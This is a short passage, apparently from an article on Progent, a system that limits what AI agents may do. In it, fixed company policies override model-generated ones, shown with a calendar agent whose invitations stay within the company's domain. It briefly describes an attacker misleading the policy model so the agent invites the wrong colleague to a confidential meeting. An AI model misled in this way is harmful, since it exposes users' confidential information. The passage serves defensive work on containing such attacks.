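Companies can limit the damage from such mistakes by setting rules that no model can change. Progent supports this with fixed policies that take priority over the generated ones. The rule that keeps the calendar agent's invitations within the company's domain could be one of these fixed policies. A model could then restrict invitations further for each request, for example to the two colleagues the employee named. If an attacker misled that model, the agent might invite the wrong colleague to a confidential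 meeting, but it could not invite the attacker's outside address.
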